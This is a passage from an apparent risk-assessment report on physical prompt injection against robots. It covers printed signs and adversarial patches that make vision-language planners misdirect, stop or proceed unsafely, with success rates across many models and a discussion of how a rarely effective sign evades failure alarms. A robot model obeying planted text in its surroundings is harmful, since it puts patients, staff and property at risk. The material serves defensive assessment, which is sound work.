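The effect carried over to real hardware. Yin and Zhang ran 2,000 trials with a tabletop arm, on tasks such as opening a drawer and stacking cubes. The arm succeeded in 71.6% of trials without a patch and in 23.0% with a printed one. Retraining the part of the model that processes images raised the success rate under attack to 67.4%.

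Two features of these tests limit what they imply for passing robots. The attacker had full access to the model's internals, which someone who leaves a patch in a public place normally lacks. The arm also worked in front of the patch for the whole task, while a delivery robot might have it in view for only a second or two. The 2% figure is a reason to suspect that patches work from farther away than text, but it can't be used as the reading share for a corridor.

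### From image share to seconds

With some geometry, an image share becomes a distance. Take a camera whose view is 90 degrees wide and 60 degrees high. At distance d it covers a rectangle 2d wide and about 1.15d high, so its area is about 2.31d². A flat sign of area A that faces the camera then fills the share

**A / (2.31 d²)**

of the image. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for d gives the greatest distance at which the sign fills 5%:

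**d = √(A / 0.1155).**

An A4 sheet has an area of 0.062 m², which gives a reading distance of about 0.7 m. An A1 poster has eight times the area, but its reading distance is about 2.1 m, less than three times as long, because the distance grows only with the square root of the area.

At 1 m/s, a brisk indoor speed for a robot, an A1 poster straight ahead is in legible range for about two seconds. In the last half metre it no longer fits in the frame, so the whole text is visible for closer to 1.6 seconds. The A4 sheet is in view for at most 0.7 seconds. Serve's robots were 13% faster in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. If they also pass signs 13% faster, each sign is in view for about 12% less time.

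A notice on a side wall is harder to read. Suppose the robot drives parallel to the wall at a distance of 1 m, with its camera pointing straight ahead. An A4 sheet never fills 5% of the image before it leaves the frame. An A1 poster does, but only for about a third of a second before its near edge leaves the frame, and at a viewing angle of 50 to 60 degrees from head-on. Success dropped sharply at those angles in the vehicle tests. Cameras that point sideways would change this result, so an assessor needs to know the position and height of each robot's cameras.

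These distances are probably too short. At 4 m, GPT-4o still followed the sign in 70% of the vehicle trials. To fill 5% of a 90-by-60-degree view at that distance, a carrier would have to be about 1.8 m², far larger than a bag or a book. So either the vehicle's camera had a narrower view, or the model read text on carriers that filled less than 5% of the image.

### Why 5% is only a rough guide

Legibility depends on how many pixels each letter gets. The share of the image that a sign fills doesn't account for the size of its letters or the resolution of the image. A sign that fills 5% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel frame covers about 104,000 pixels. In a 12-megapixel photograph, a sign covers that many pixels if it fills less than 1% of the frame. The extra pixels help only if they reach the model, and some systems shrink images first to save time.

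The models that Ling and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may read smaller text. If a newer model needed only a quarter of the image share, 1.25% instead of 5%, all the distances would double. The A4 sheet would be legible from 1.5 m and the A1 poster from 4.2 m, and the poster would be in range for about four seconds at 1 m/s. A software update could therefore raise a fleet's reading share even if its cameras and routes stayed the same.

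The calculation is useful for ruling places out. For example, a sheet of paper on a wall 20 m from the nearest robot route is unlikely to matter. For the remaining places, a direct test is better. The operator can put up a harmless notice, drive the robot past it on ordinary trips, and ask the robot's model to copy out any text in the recorded images. The share of passes in which the copy is correct estimates the reading share. Because the model only has to transcribe, the result doesn't depend on whether it would obey instructions in the text. The test should cover busy periods, when people block the view, and be repeated after a change of camera or model.

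### More than one look

A passing robot usually takes several images of a sign. If it gets two looks, each with a 40% chance of being legible, and the looks are independent, then the chance that at least one is legible is

**1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 64%.**

The same formula gives over 99.99% for 20 looks. A camera taking ten frames a second collects 20 in two seconds, so almost every robot would seem able to read almost every sign.

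That conclusion is wrong because successive frames are not independent. The robot moves only 10 cm in the tenth of a second between frames, so the light is the same, the angle has hardly changed, and anyone blocking the sign is still there. If the model couldn't make out the letters in one frame, it probably can't in the next. In the extreme case, where all 20 frames succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 40%. The true figure is between 40% and nearly 100%, and only a test on whole passes can narrow it down.

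The frames also differ in quality. Ling and colleagues point out that the text grows larger and clearer as a robot approaches a sign. The best frame therefore matters more than the number of frames. Without a test, the legibility of that frame is a reasonable first estimate for the whole pass.

A large vision-language planner can be slow, so some robots may send it images much less often, perhaps only when they need a new decision. If a robot sends an image every five seconds and a poster is in legible range for two seconds, the planner will receive an image it could read the poster in on only 40% of passes, however sharp the camera is.

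In this case the 64% is more realistic, because the moment when the planner takes its image varies between passes, so whether it catches the poster on the first pass has little bearing on the second. A robot that passes twice has a 64% chance of reading the poster at least once, and this figure is used to estimate how many distinct robots have read it. The exposure formula instead uses the expected number of legible passes, which is 2 × 40%, or 0.8, whether or not the two passes are independent.

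## Estimating how many robot models will obey the same sign

A robot that can read a planted sign may still ignore it. The compliance rate varies by model, so a place with several kinds of robot needs an estimate for each. Some published tests measure whether one sign keeps working when the scene or the robot's task changes, which determines how reliably it affects a single fleet. Others measure whether a sign works on many models, and therefore whether robots from different makers would fail together.

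### One sign in many scenes and tasks

A planted sign tuned to one camera view may fail on another, because passing robots see it from different angles and while doing different tasks.

Burbano and colleagues measured this loss on a task in which a drone must choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing. When they tuned each sign to a single image, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 84% of trials on that image but in only 48% of trials on held-back images. Signs tuned to a set of images succeeded in 73% of trials on those images and 71% on unseen ones. Tuning to a set therefore reduced success in the known scene but increased it by more elsewhere. Results on unseen images are the better guide for a location-bound attack, because the attacker can't control what else is in view.

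They repeated the test with two other tasks and with InternVL, the open model. All the signs in this table were made for many scenes:

| Task | GPT-4o, known images | GPT-4o, unseen images | InternVL, known images | InternVL, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rooftop | 73% | 71% | 66% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 92% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Driving | 82% | 82% | 55% | 51% |

The signs' success rate on unseen images barely fell for GPT-4o but dropped by up to 26 points for InternVL. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. InternVL also made the attacker's preferred choice for 15% to 33% of unseen images without a sign, so its success rates overstate the signs' effect.

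The team then printed signs and tested them on a small robot car with another vehicle in its way. The right decision was to stop, so the attack succeeded if the model output a command to proceed. GPT-4o output that command in about 88% and 93% of trials in two arrangements, and InternVL in 54% and 42%. Without a sign, the rates were 4% and 17%.

The researchers optimised the signs separately for GPT-4o and InternVL, so the results show that an attacker who can query a model can make a sign for it. They don't show how InternVL would respond to a sign made for GPT-4o, which we would need to know to estimate the exposure in a corridor used by robots running both models.

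A sign's success can depend more on the robot's task than on the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues photographed their sorting table in three layouts and found that the layout mattered less than the wording of the user's command. Across three commands, the attack success rate ranged from 19% to 32% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models were most vulnerable to the command that spelled out the whole sorting rule. One group of five notes never worked under the two shorter commands, but succeeded in 38% of Gemini's trials under the detailed one. A hospital that tests its robots only on medicine deliveries could miss a sign that works when they collect laundry.

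### One sign on many models

Ling and colleagues tested the most models on robot-like tasks. They selected the text of their signs without querying the systems they were attacking. Their three kinds of task in two simulators give six success rates for each of the ten models:

| Model | Lowest of six | Highest of six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1 Pro, version 002 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 88% | 98% | 96% |
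| Gemini 1 Pro, "latest" version | 80% | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 98% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 98% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64% | 92% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 44% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 35% | 28% |

Nine of the ten models average above 60%. On the real vehicle, the six models tested had rates between 80% and 98%. Taken at face value, these results suggest a mixed fleet offers little protection. The researchers suggest that the one clear exception, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have been worse at reading text in images. In that case, its low score reflects a low reading share rather than resistance to the sign.

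These results don't apply directly to a real building. The researchers gave every model the same name and addressed it by that name on their signs, but robots from different makers are unlikely to share a name.

In a small test in the same study, the researchers assigned a name to four assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Doubao and Gemini) and asked them to count the traffic lights in a picture. All four obeyed text in the picture that addressed them by the assigned name, and none obeyed text addressed to a different name. When the text addressed nobody, ChatGPT and Claude obeyed it, while Doubao and Gemini kept counting.

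A sign that names one robot may not affect the others, and a sign that names none may affect only some robots. The test was far too small to show how many. If each assistant counts as one observation, two out of four is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 93%. The test also used an invented name, so it doesn't show that a robot would respond the same way to its product name.

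How much the models agree also depends on the sign's language. The six models in this part of the study obeyed English signs between 85% and 98% of the time. With Chinese signs, GPT-4o still obeyed 88% of the time, but Gemini 1 Pro fell to 58%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 23% and Llama 3.2 90B to 12%. Models that read more languages well would probably behave more alike.

### Why an average over many signs can mislead

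The averages quoted earlier from Samarakoon and colleagues, 5% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 27% to 29% for the other two models, cover twenty attack notes whose success rates varied widely. Five of the notes never produced the attacker's outcome on any model, and neither did a neutral control note.

Two notes worked on all three models, with average success rates of 80% and 67%. The success of other notes varied widely by model. One succeeded in 86% of trials on GPT-4o and 68% on Gemini, but only 2% on Qwen. Another worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands and never on the other two models.

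Suppose each of these models accounts for a third of the legible passes at some spot. A note picked at random from the twenty would affect about 20% of those passes, while the most effective one would affect 80%. An attacker who has tried several notes won't pick at random, so an assessor should ask a supplier for the result of the most effective sign as well as the average.

The reason for a low rate also matters. In about 80% of failed attacks on Qwen, the model's stated reasoning didn't mention the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that Qwen was mostly inattentive to the text, and warn that its robustness may be brittle. A later version that pays closer attention to its surroundings could be easier to mislead.

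*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* tests a larger set of attacks, but only in simulated homes. An automated system wrote malicious instructions for 3,957 combinations of task and scene, and the researchers tested them on six models. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o judged the robot's response harmful. The success rates were 75% for a Qwen3-VL model, 59% for GPT-4o, 56% for Gemini 2.0, 32% for DeepSeek-VL2, 30% for GLM-4.5 and 21% for Claude 3.5.

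Because the text changed with the task and scene, these rates measure a method of writing signs, not any single sign. They still limit how often the models can have failed together. Only 21% of the attacks worked on Claude, so at most 21% worked on all six models. For Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o, the rates were 75% and 59%, which add up to 134%, so at least 34% of the attacks must have worked on both. The overlap would be 44% if the two models failed independently, but based on the published totals it could be anywhere from 34% to 59%.

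The same researchers also tried to stop the models from carrying out legitimate tasks. The share of tasks with a successful plan fell from 53% to 13% for GPT-4o and from 60% to 14% for Qwen3-VL. (The paper gives GPT-4o's relative drop as 57%, but these figures imply about 75%.) DeepSeek-VL2's share fell only from 12% to 10%, but that is little reason to prefer it, because it seldom produced a successful plan even without an attack.

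### The same model in different tests

The newest models in these tests appear in a study of smart glasses, which raise a similar problem because a moving camera sends whatever is in view to a model. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on more than 200 photographs, taken with Meta glasses in indoor spaces where the researchers had placed printed text. At 1 m, the text attack succeeded in 67% of cases on Qwen3-VL-235B, 50% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41% on Gemini 3 Flash, 26% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

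GPT-4o also appears in the four robot-related studies, with very different results:

| Test | What counted as success | GPT-4o | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues, at 1 m | The answer met the attacker's aim for that task | 26% | 7% to 67% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | The model chose the attacker's item and basket | 27% | 5% to 29% |
| *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* | A judge model found the response harmful | 59% | 21% to 75% |
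| Burbano and colleagues, printed signs | The model told the car to proceed | 88% to 93% | 42% to 54% |
| Ling and colleagues, simulators | The answer contained a target word | 93% on average | 28% to 98% |

The model is nearly the same in each row, but the tests differ. Burbano and colleagues optimised their signs against GPT-4o. Ling and colleagues addressed the model by name and counted any answer containing the target word as a success. The smart-glasses test for wrong directions did not count an answer as a success if it openly credited the sign. An assessor who uses one of these figures therefore also adopts that test's attacker and definition of harm.

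The ranking of models in one test also may not hold in another. Qwen3-VL-32B was the most resistant of the three models on the sorting table, while another Qwen3-VL model was the most vulnerable of six in the simulated homes. In the smart-glasses results, Qwen3-VL-235B had more than twice the success rate of the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B. Knowing which model family a robot uses is therefore not enough to estimate its compliance rate.

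The ranking of models can reverse between tasks. In the smart-glasses study, attempts to make the model refuse its task succeeded every time on Gemini 2.5 Flash but 4% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash. Attempts to obtain wrong directions succeeded 23% of the time on the older model and 54% on the newer one. Upgrading to the newer model would have reduced the risk of refusals but increased the risk of wrong directions.

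None of the tests described here used a model released in 2026, so they can't show whether the current generation is safer. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, the Gemini 1 and Claude 3.5 models, Llama 3.2 and InternVL2.5 date from 2024 or earlier, and Qwen3-VL, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash date from 2025. These results still matter for robots that run older models, and a robot with its model stored on board may keep the same one for years.

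### Printed patterns spread less easily than words

Any model that reads English can read the same English sentence, while an adversarial patch exploits the way a particular network processes pixels. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes tests, across a collection of more than 40 models, of whether images computed to make one model answer harmful requests also worked on others. The images rarely worked on models for which they hadn't been made, though transfer was partly successful between models that started from identical weights and then received somewhat different training.

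The paper contrasts this with earlier work on text, in which strings of characters computed on open models also got past the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. The comparison concerns harmful answers from chatbots, so it gives no rate for robots, but it suggests that a mixed fleet will protect better against patches than against written signs.

Tests on commercial products support the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four car models past altered traffic signs. All four came from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and computed the stickers using two openly available detectors. They tested stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using only the types each car could recognise,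 which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, with three runs each.

The attacks succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% on models the attacker hadn't used. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations.

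Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. That car still recognised every speed limit sign, and the only other car that could recognise stop signs resisted all six attacks on them. The 6.67% is therefore a poor prediction for any particular car. A fleet of the vulnerable model would have been exposed to two attacks that worked in all three runs, and a fleet of any of the other three models to none.

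According to Wang and colleagues, one likely reason for the failures is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its location, even if the sign disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. The low success rate for hiding signs is therefore weak evidence that false signs would also fail.

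The tests also took place in sunshine on an empty rooftop car park, at 5 mph, with cars from 2023 and 2024 whose sign recognition doesn't follow written instructions. They show that success on research models is a poor predictor of success on products, but they can't be used to estimate how often a robot with a vision-language planner would obey a sign. No comparable test of several commercial robots seems to be public.

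### What a mixture of models changes

In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security researchers argued that the dominance of Microsoft's software was a security risk because one flaw could affect most of the world's computers at once. Their argument started a long debate about software monocultures. It also applies to robots, but a simple calculation shows that variety among robots reduces the risk less than one might expect.

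Suppose that any given model has a 70% chance of being vulnerable to a sign, and that a vulnerable model always obeys it. If all the robots in a building run the same model, there is a 70% chance that they all obey and a 30% chance that none does. Now suppose the robots run four models in equal shares, and that each model's vulnerability is independent of the others. The chance that all four are vulnerable is

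**0.7⁴ = 24%,**

and the chance that at least one is vulnerable is

**1 − 0.3⁴ = 99%.**

The full distribution is:

| Share of robots that obey | One shared model | Four independent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1% |
| A quarter | 0% | 8% |
| Half | 0% | 26% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 41% |
| All | 70% | 24% |

The expected share is 70% in both columns. Each of the four models makes up a quarter of the robots and has a 70% chance of being vulnerable, so each adds 17.5 percentage points to the expected share. Model diversity doesn't change the expected number of affected passes, but it makes extreme outcomes less likely and intermediate ones more likely.

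Whether that is an improvement depends on how many working robots the building needs. A hospital that needs at least half of its robots to work properly will fail to cope 70% of the time with one shared model. With four models, it fails only when three or four of them are vulnerable, which happens 65% of the time, so the improvement is small. If the hospital needs three quarters of its robots, it fails 92% of the time with four models, compared with 70% with one.

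Buying different models is a better precaution for a hospital whose robots already resist most signs than for one whose robots obey almost any sign. If each model has a 20% chance of being vulnerable to a sign, that sign will mislead every robot in a single-model fleet 20% of the time, but more than half the robots in a four-model fleet only 3% of the time.

Some harms need only one affected robot. For example, one robot that stops in the doorway of the only lift can hold up all the others. For harms like this, using four models is worse than using one at any level of vulnerability between 0% and 100%, because the attacker has four chances to find a weak one. At 20% vulnerability, the chance that at least one of the four obeys is 59%.

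The independence assumption is also optimistic. Two of the notes on the sorting table worked on all three models, and GPT-4o and Gemini often failed on the same notes. Suppose that half of all signs affect the four models alike, so that all obey or none does, and that the models respond independently to the other half. The chance that all four obey is then 47%, midway between 70% for the first half and 24% for the second. The chance that at least one obeys is 85%, and the expected share of models that obey remains 70%.

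Real fleets are seldom equal in size either. If model *i* makes a share *w*ᵢ of the legible passes and all the models are equally vulnerable, the spread of outcomes is the same as for

**1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)**

independent models in equal shares. This is the effective number of models. In the earlier example of a hospital lift, one company's delivery robots make 90 passes a day and another company's cleaning robot makes two. Even if the two companies use different models, the effective number is only 1.04. On paper the hospital has two suppliers, but for this purpose it has a monoculture.

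### When a mixture lowers the average

Having a mix of robot models reduces the expected harm if the attacker has to tailor the sign to one model. Suppose a sign has a 70% chance of working on the model it was made for and no chance of working on any other. In a building where every robot is that model, the expected share of affected robots is 70%. With four models in equal shares, it falls to a quarter of that, or 17.5%.

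Most cases will lie somewhere in between. Let *v* be the chance that the sign works on the model for which it was made, *w* that model's share of the legible passes, and *t* the sign's success on the other models as a fraction of *v*. The expected share is then

**v × (w + (1 − w) × t).**

With *v* at 70%, four equal models and *t* at 0.5, the expected share is 44%. When *t* is 1, the sign works equally well on every model, so the expected share equals *v*, 70%.

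The most important number is therefore *t*, and the evidence suggests that it differs between signs. For a patch computed on one model, *t* may be close to zero on unrelated models. For an ordinary written sign, it may be close to 1 among models that read well and defer to what they read. Judging by the small test with four assistants, a sign that addresses one robot by name might have a *t* closer to that of a patch.

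An attacker would sensibly target the most common model. If one model makes 70% of the passes and three others make 10% each, a fully tailored sign affects 49% of passes on average, compared with 17.5% when all four models have equal shares. So adding a few unusual robots to a large uniform fleet doesn't help much. The attacker could leave a separate sign for each model, which would restore the average to 70%, but every extra sign gives staff another chance to notice something odd.

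### When several brands amount to one model

Robots from different brands can run the same model, or models with a common ancestor, and a weakness in one model can carry over to related ones. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) took a patch computed on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, and tested it on OpenVLA-oft, a version that had received further training. In simulation, OpenVLA-oft completed 98.25% of its tasks without the patch and only 5.75% with it.

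Two companies that adapted OpenVLA for their own robots might each regard their model as proprietary, yet one patch could disable both, because further training doesn't guarantee that the models fail independently. The result also depended on the method used to compute the patch. With three older methods, the second model still completed between 41% and 69% of its tasks on average. Testing a fleet against today's patches may therefore underestimate how many of its models a future patch could disable.

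It is hard to tell from the outside whether robots share a base model. A hospital might buy robots from two developers without knowing that both use Gemini Robotics ER 2 as the planner. Robots that used different models when they were bought can also end up sharing one after a software update or a merger. The only reliable way to find out is to ask each supplier which base model and version its robots use, and whether that model makes the decision that a sign could corrupt. The last question matters because two robots may use different models to control their arms but the same one to choose their next job.

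Products from one company don't always fail together. Ling and colleagues found an average success rate of 79% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from Anthropic. The exact model version is more informative than the brand of the robot or the model.

In reply to Geer, the computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in 2009 that the fear of monocultures was too simple. Uniform computers are easier to configure properly, and software can introduce variety automatically, for example by arranging each copy of a program differently in memory. An exploit that relies on one arrangement then fails on most machines, even though they all run the same program.

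The first part of their reply also applies to robots. A hospital with one robot model has only one model to test and one supplier to call, but with four it has to keep track of four sets of updates. If the testing budget is limited, four poorly tested models may each be more vulnerable than one well-tested model, which would raise the expected harm.

Automatically varying each copy, as some software defences do, is harder with robot models. Rearranging a program's memory breaks the exploit without changing the program's normal behaviour. But a written sign works through the meaning of its words, so any copy of the model that understands the words may still obey them. Random changes to the camera image might disrupt some adversarial patches, but they would leave a large, clear sentence legible.

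### Choosing a rate for an actual fleet

An assessor can start by listing each robot's base model and version, then grouping the robots that share a base model. Each group that can act on written text needs its own estimate of how often its robots obey the sign, weighted by the number of times they pass close enough to read it.

The published averages range from 5% to 98%, which is too wide to give a single estimate for an untested planner. It is better to calculate the exposure twice, using the low figure for an attacker who leaves an untested note and the high figure for one who has tried out signs on the same model.

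Tests on the actual robots would narrow the range. The operator can show every group of robots the same set of signs, designed to trigger harmless actions, in a closed-off area. It should record the result for each sign separately, because totals don't show whether the groups fail together. Suppose two groups each obey ten out of twenty signs. If their failures are independent, both groups should obey about five of the same signs. If they obey the same ten, the two groups behave as one model for this set of signs, even if their suppliers give them different names. Twenty signs give only a rough estimate, and a software update to either group can change the result.

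## Estimating how long the sign stays before someone removes it

The last factor in the exposure formula is the *time in place*, the number of days between someone putting up the sign and someone taking it down. Computer security has a similar measure, dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected. The time in place can be longer than the time the sign goes unnoticed, because the sign keeps affecting robots until someone removes it.

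Nobody appears to have published a figure for how long signs aimed at robots stay up before someone removes them. The closest comparisons are fake QR-code stickers on parking machines, card skimmers (devices that criminals fit to cash machines and fuel pumps to copy card details) and break-ins to computer networks. These can show how people discover an attack and roughly how long that takes.

Someone may find a planted sign during a scheduled inspection, or walk past it and think it looks out of place. Otherwise, the first clue may be that several robots have failed at the same spot.

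### Scheduled inspection

If someone checks a place every *I* days and always notices a planted sign, a sign that went up at a random moment stays for *I*/2 days on average. But inspectors miss things. If each check has an independent chance *q* of noticing the sign, the average becomes

**I × (1/q − 1/2).**

A weekly check that never misses takes an average of 3.5 days to find a sign. Daily checks that each have a one-in-four chance of noticing the sign take just as long, so how closely people look can matter as much as how often they look.

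People struggle to keep looking closely for something rare. The U.S. Secret Service's *Law Enforcement Agencies Conduct EBT Fraud and Card Skimming Outreach* (2025) describes a sweep in North Carolina that recovered 17 skimmers from about 3,300 payment terminals, fuel pumps and cash machines, or about one in 200. Staff who check corridors for planted signs would probably find far fewer, and might soon stop reading each notice.

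Even so, inspections can find objects that other people miss. In *Kiss from a Rogue*, Scaife, Bowers and colleagues studied Florida's records of 2,072 skimmers in fuel pumps between 2015 and 2018. Their contacts told them that the state's routine inspections had found most of the skimmers. Customers had little chance of finding them because they were inside the pumps.

There seem to be no public figures on how often warehouses, hospitals or cities check for stray notices, so an assessor has to ask who looks at each spot, when, and why. In a staffed warehouse, supervisors may walk the aisles every shift, so the delay could be hours. In a fenced area where only robots work, people may enter just for repairs, and a sign could stay until something breaks down nearby. Cleaners visit a hospital corridor often but may not judge whether a notice belongs there, so the delay depends more on *q* than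 on *I*.

How long a sign stays on a public sidewalk depends mainly on whether anyone is responsible for checking. *Christchurch motorists warned after scammers plant fake payment QR codes* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the council in Christchurch, New Zealand, said it would check its meters daily after fake stickers appeared on parking machines. *Sunderland issues warning over fake parking QR codes* (TransportXtra, 2025) also reports daily checks in Sunderland, England. These checks cover the councils' own machines, but the lamp post, shop window and builder's fence beside them may belong to other owners who don't check.

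A daily check can also be too slow for a busy place. The US Federal Trade Commission advises owners of fuel pumps to inspect them daily, but Scaife and colleagues point out that a skimmer at a busy station could copy hundreds of cards in 24 hours. At a hospital lift with 200 robot passes a day, robots would pass a sign an average of 100 times before a daily check found it, even if the check never missed one.

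Someone can put up another sign after the first is removed. Money Laundering News' *Inside the Secret Service's Nationwide Crackdown on Card Skimming* (2026) reports that criminals sometimes reinstalled card skimmers within days or hours of an inspection. If a sign goes back up, its second stay also counts towards the days in place.

### A passer-by who finds it odd

If 500 people a day walk past a planted sign and one in 1,000 reports it, there will be one report every two days on average. Adding a perfect weekly inspection shortens the average time to first discovery to about 1.4 days, because either a report or an inspection can reveal the sign.

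The two-day estimate assumes that each person who walks by the sign has an independent chance of removing it. In a hospital corridor, many of the same nurses and porters pass every day, and someone who ignored the sign on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday. A sign that is still there after a few days could stay for months. A sidewalk has more newcomers, but they are less likely to know what belongs there or whom to tell. Warehouse staff know their building well, but they may assume that another team put up a new label for the robots.

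In the parking cases, the person who noticed the fake code was sometimes an employee and sometimes a stranger. STV News' *Drivers issued warning after fake QR codes stuck to ticket machines* mentions a parking attendant in Scotland who spotted one in June 2025. Gothamist's *Parking in NYC is hard enough* (2025) reports that the original warning in New York that month came from a tourist who posted on Reddit after reaching the fake payment page. Unlike a person who loses money and has a reason to complain, a robot that goes to the wrong room does not report the problem.

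Parking staff can also recognize some false signs immediately. The Canadian city of Kelowna doesn't use QR codes on its pay stations, so an employee who sees one there knows it is false. Few hospitals could apply the same rule to paper notices in corridors, because most post real ones there.

Whoever notices the sign must also be able to get it removed. The City of Mississauga's *City warns about fraudulent QR codes on parking machines* (2026) reports that staff responded within an hour of learning about the scam to find and remove roughly 80 stickers. The city asks residents to report any others by calling 311, its general information number. A visitor who sees a strange notice in a hospital may have no such number, and the nurse they tell may not know which department is responsible.

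Sometimes the person who notices the sign throws it away. This ends the attack, but nobody may then look for other signs or check the robots that passed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Quishing’* (2025) found a similar problem in British car parks. Of 373 local authorities that answered its requests, 123 had received reports of fake QR codes in the past year, but council staff often removed the stickers without recording where they had been.

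### A cluster of failures at one spot

If several robots stop at the same place for no clear reason, something there is probably causing it, so their failures can reveal a sign that nobody has noticed. Banks find skimmers in much the same way. Holmes explains in *How to uncover common point of purchase* that analysts look for the merchant where criminals probably stole the card numbers, and that they can do this only after fraud has caused a loss. An alarm based on robot failures likewise can't work until some robots have failed.

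Suppose the fleet software raises an alarm when three of the last 20 passes at one spot ended in an unexplained stop. A stop is unexplained if neither a person in the way nor a known fault accounts for it. Suppose also that 1% of passes normally end like this, and that the passes are independent. The chance of three or more stops in 20 passes is then

**1 − (0.99²⁰ + 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ + 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸) = 0.1%.**

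The terms in brackets are the chances of no stops, one stop and two stops.

The software checks a new window after every pass, so even a false alarm rate of one window in 1,000 is not negligible. With 60 passes a day, a spot would produce a false alarm roughly once every four months. A hospital that watched 50 such spots would have one every two or three days, which is about as many as its staff could be expected to take seriously.

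Now suppose that someone puts up a sign that stops 40% of passes, perhaps because half of the passing robots can read it and 80% of those obey. The third stop comes after an average of

**3 / 0.4 = 7.5 passes.**

If the 60 daily passes are spread evenly over 24 hours, this takes three hours. The 20-pass limit hardly matters, because the chance of fewer than three stops in the first 20 passes is 0.4%.

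The three-hour figure requires operators to share a count. Suppose the 60 passes come from three operators with 20 each, who share nothing and only reroute their own robots after an alarm. Each operator then needs 7.5 of its own passes to reach an alarm, which takes nine hours. Each also has three affected passes, for a total of nine, while pooled reports would have limited the total to three.

If the first operator to raise an alarm takes down the sign instead, all three benefit. The sign then affects about five passes in total, on average, and stays up for about five hours. Much of the harm in the first case therefore comes from leaving the sign on the wall. Pooling saves another two hours and two affected passes.

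### How traffic changes the harm

Under scheduled inspection, the sign stays up equally long however many robots pass, so the number of affected passes grows in proportion to the traffic. Under a failure alarm, more traffic also brings the third stop sooner. The table continues the example of a sign that stops 40% of passes, and assumes that inspections never miss it:

| Passes per day | Affected passes, weekly inspection | Affected passes, daily inspection | Affected passes, pooled alarm | Average time to the alarm |
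|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 9 hours |
| 60 | 84 | 12 | 3 | 3 hours |
| 200 | 280 | 40 | 3 | 54 minutes |
| 600 | 840 | 120 | 3 | 18 minutes |

An alarm is therefore most useful at busy places such as lifts and charging docks. Where robots pass only twice a day, a weekly inspection would end the attack after about three affected passes, and an alarm would not reduce that number.

The constant three in the table assumes that someone removes the sign or closes the route as soon as the alarm sounds. If that takes two hours, a spot with 60 passes a day has two more affected passes, and a spot with 600 has 20 more. At very busy spots, most of the remaining harm happens while people are on their way. If there is another route, the software can avoid this harm by sending robots around the spot until someone has looked at it.

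The number of affected passes before the alarm doesn't depend on how persuasive the sign is either, as long as it stops robots often enough to cause three stops within 20 passes. A sign that stops robots on 80% of passes sets off the alarm after fewer than four passes on average, instead of 7.5, but three passes are affected in both cases.

### When the alarm fails

Some errors don't look like failures. A robot that follows a planted sign to the wrong ward may drive smoothly, unload and record a completed delivery. A nurse who complains later will mention the ward, not the lift where the robot read the sign. To find the sign, the operator would have to compare the routes of all the misdirected robots and look for a shared location. A false gauge reading from an inspection robot is even harder to catch, because someone may have to check the gauge by hand to notice the error.

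A sign that seldom works can also stay below the threshold. If unexplained stops rise from 1% of passes to 5%, a given set of 20 passes has less than an 8% chance of including three of them. The alarm then takes an average of about 140 passes and seven stops to go off. At a stop rate of 3%, it takes roughly 420 passes, or a week at 60 passes a day. The rate could be this low if the sign affects only robots carrying laundry, or only one model in a mixed fleet. Counting stops separately for each task and model would help, because unaffected passes would no longer dilute the rate.

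The rule also depends on robots rarely stopping for other reasons. In front of a crowded lift, robots may stop on 10% of passes for unrecorded reasons. Three or more stops would then occur in 32% of 20-pass windows with no sign present. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but a real sign would affect more passes before triggering an alarm.

Many logs may record when and where a robot stopped, but not why. A cluster of stops can still be visible in such a log, but the log isn't enough to tell whether the cause is a planted sign, a wet floor, a weak wireless signal or a badly parked trolley. Someone therefore has to visit the spot and may find nothing obviously wrong. An image from the moment of the stop, or the text the model had just read, would shorten the search considerably.

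If a sign resembles the hospital's own notices, the person who answers the alarm may also conclude that the robots were right to stop, and leave the sign up. The software might even classify the stops as explained and not count them. Official markings don't reliably show that something is genuine. Of the Florida skimmer reports that recorded whether an approved security measure was in place, 90% listed one, and inspectors found fake or incorrect seals on some pumps. To find out whether a notice is genuine, staff need to ask the person who supposedly put it up, which is slow at night and may be impossible on a sidewalk.

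### What operators share in 2026

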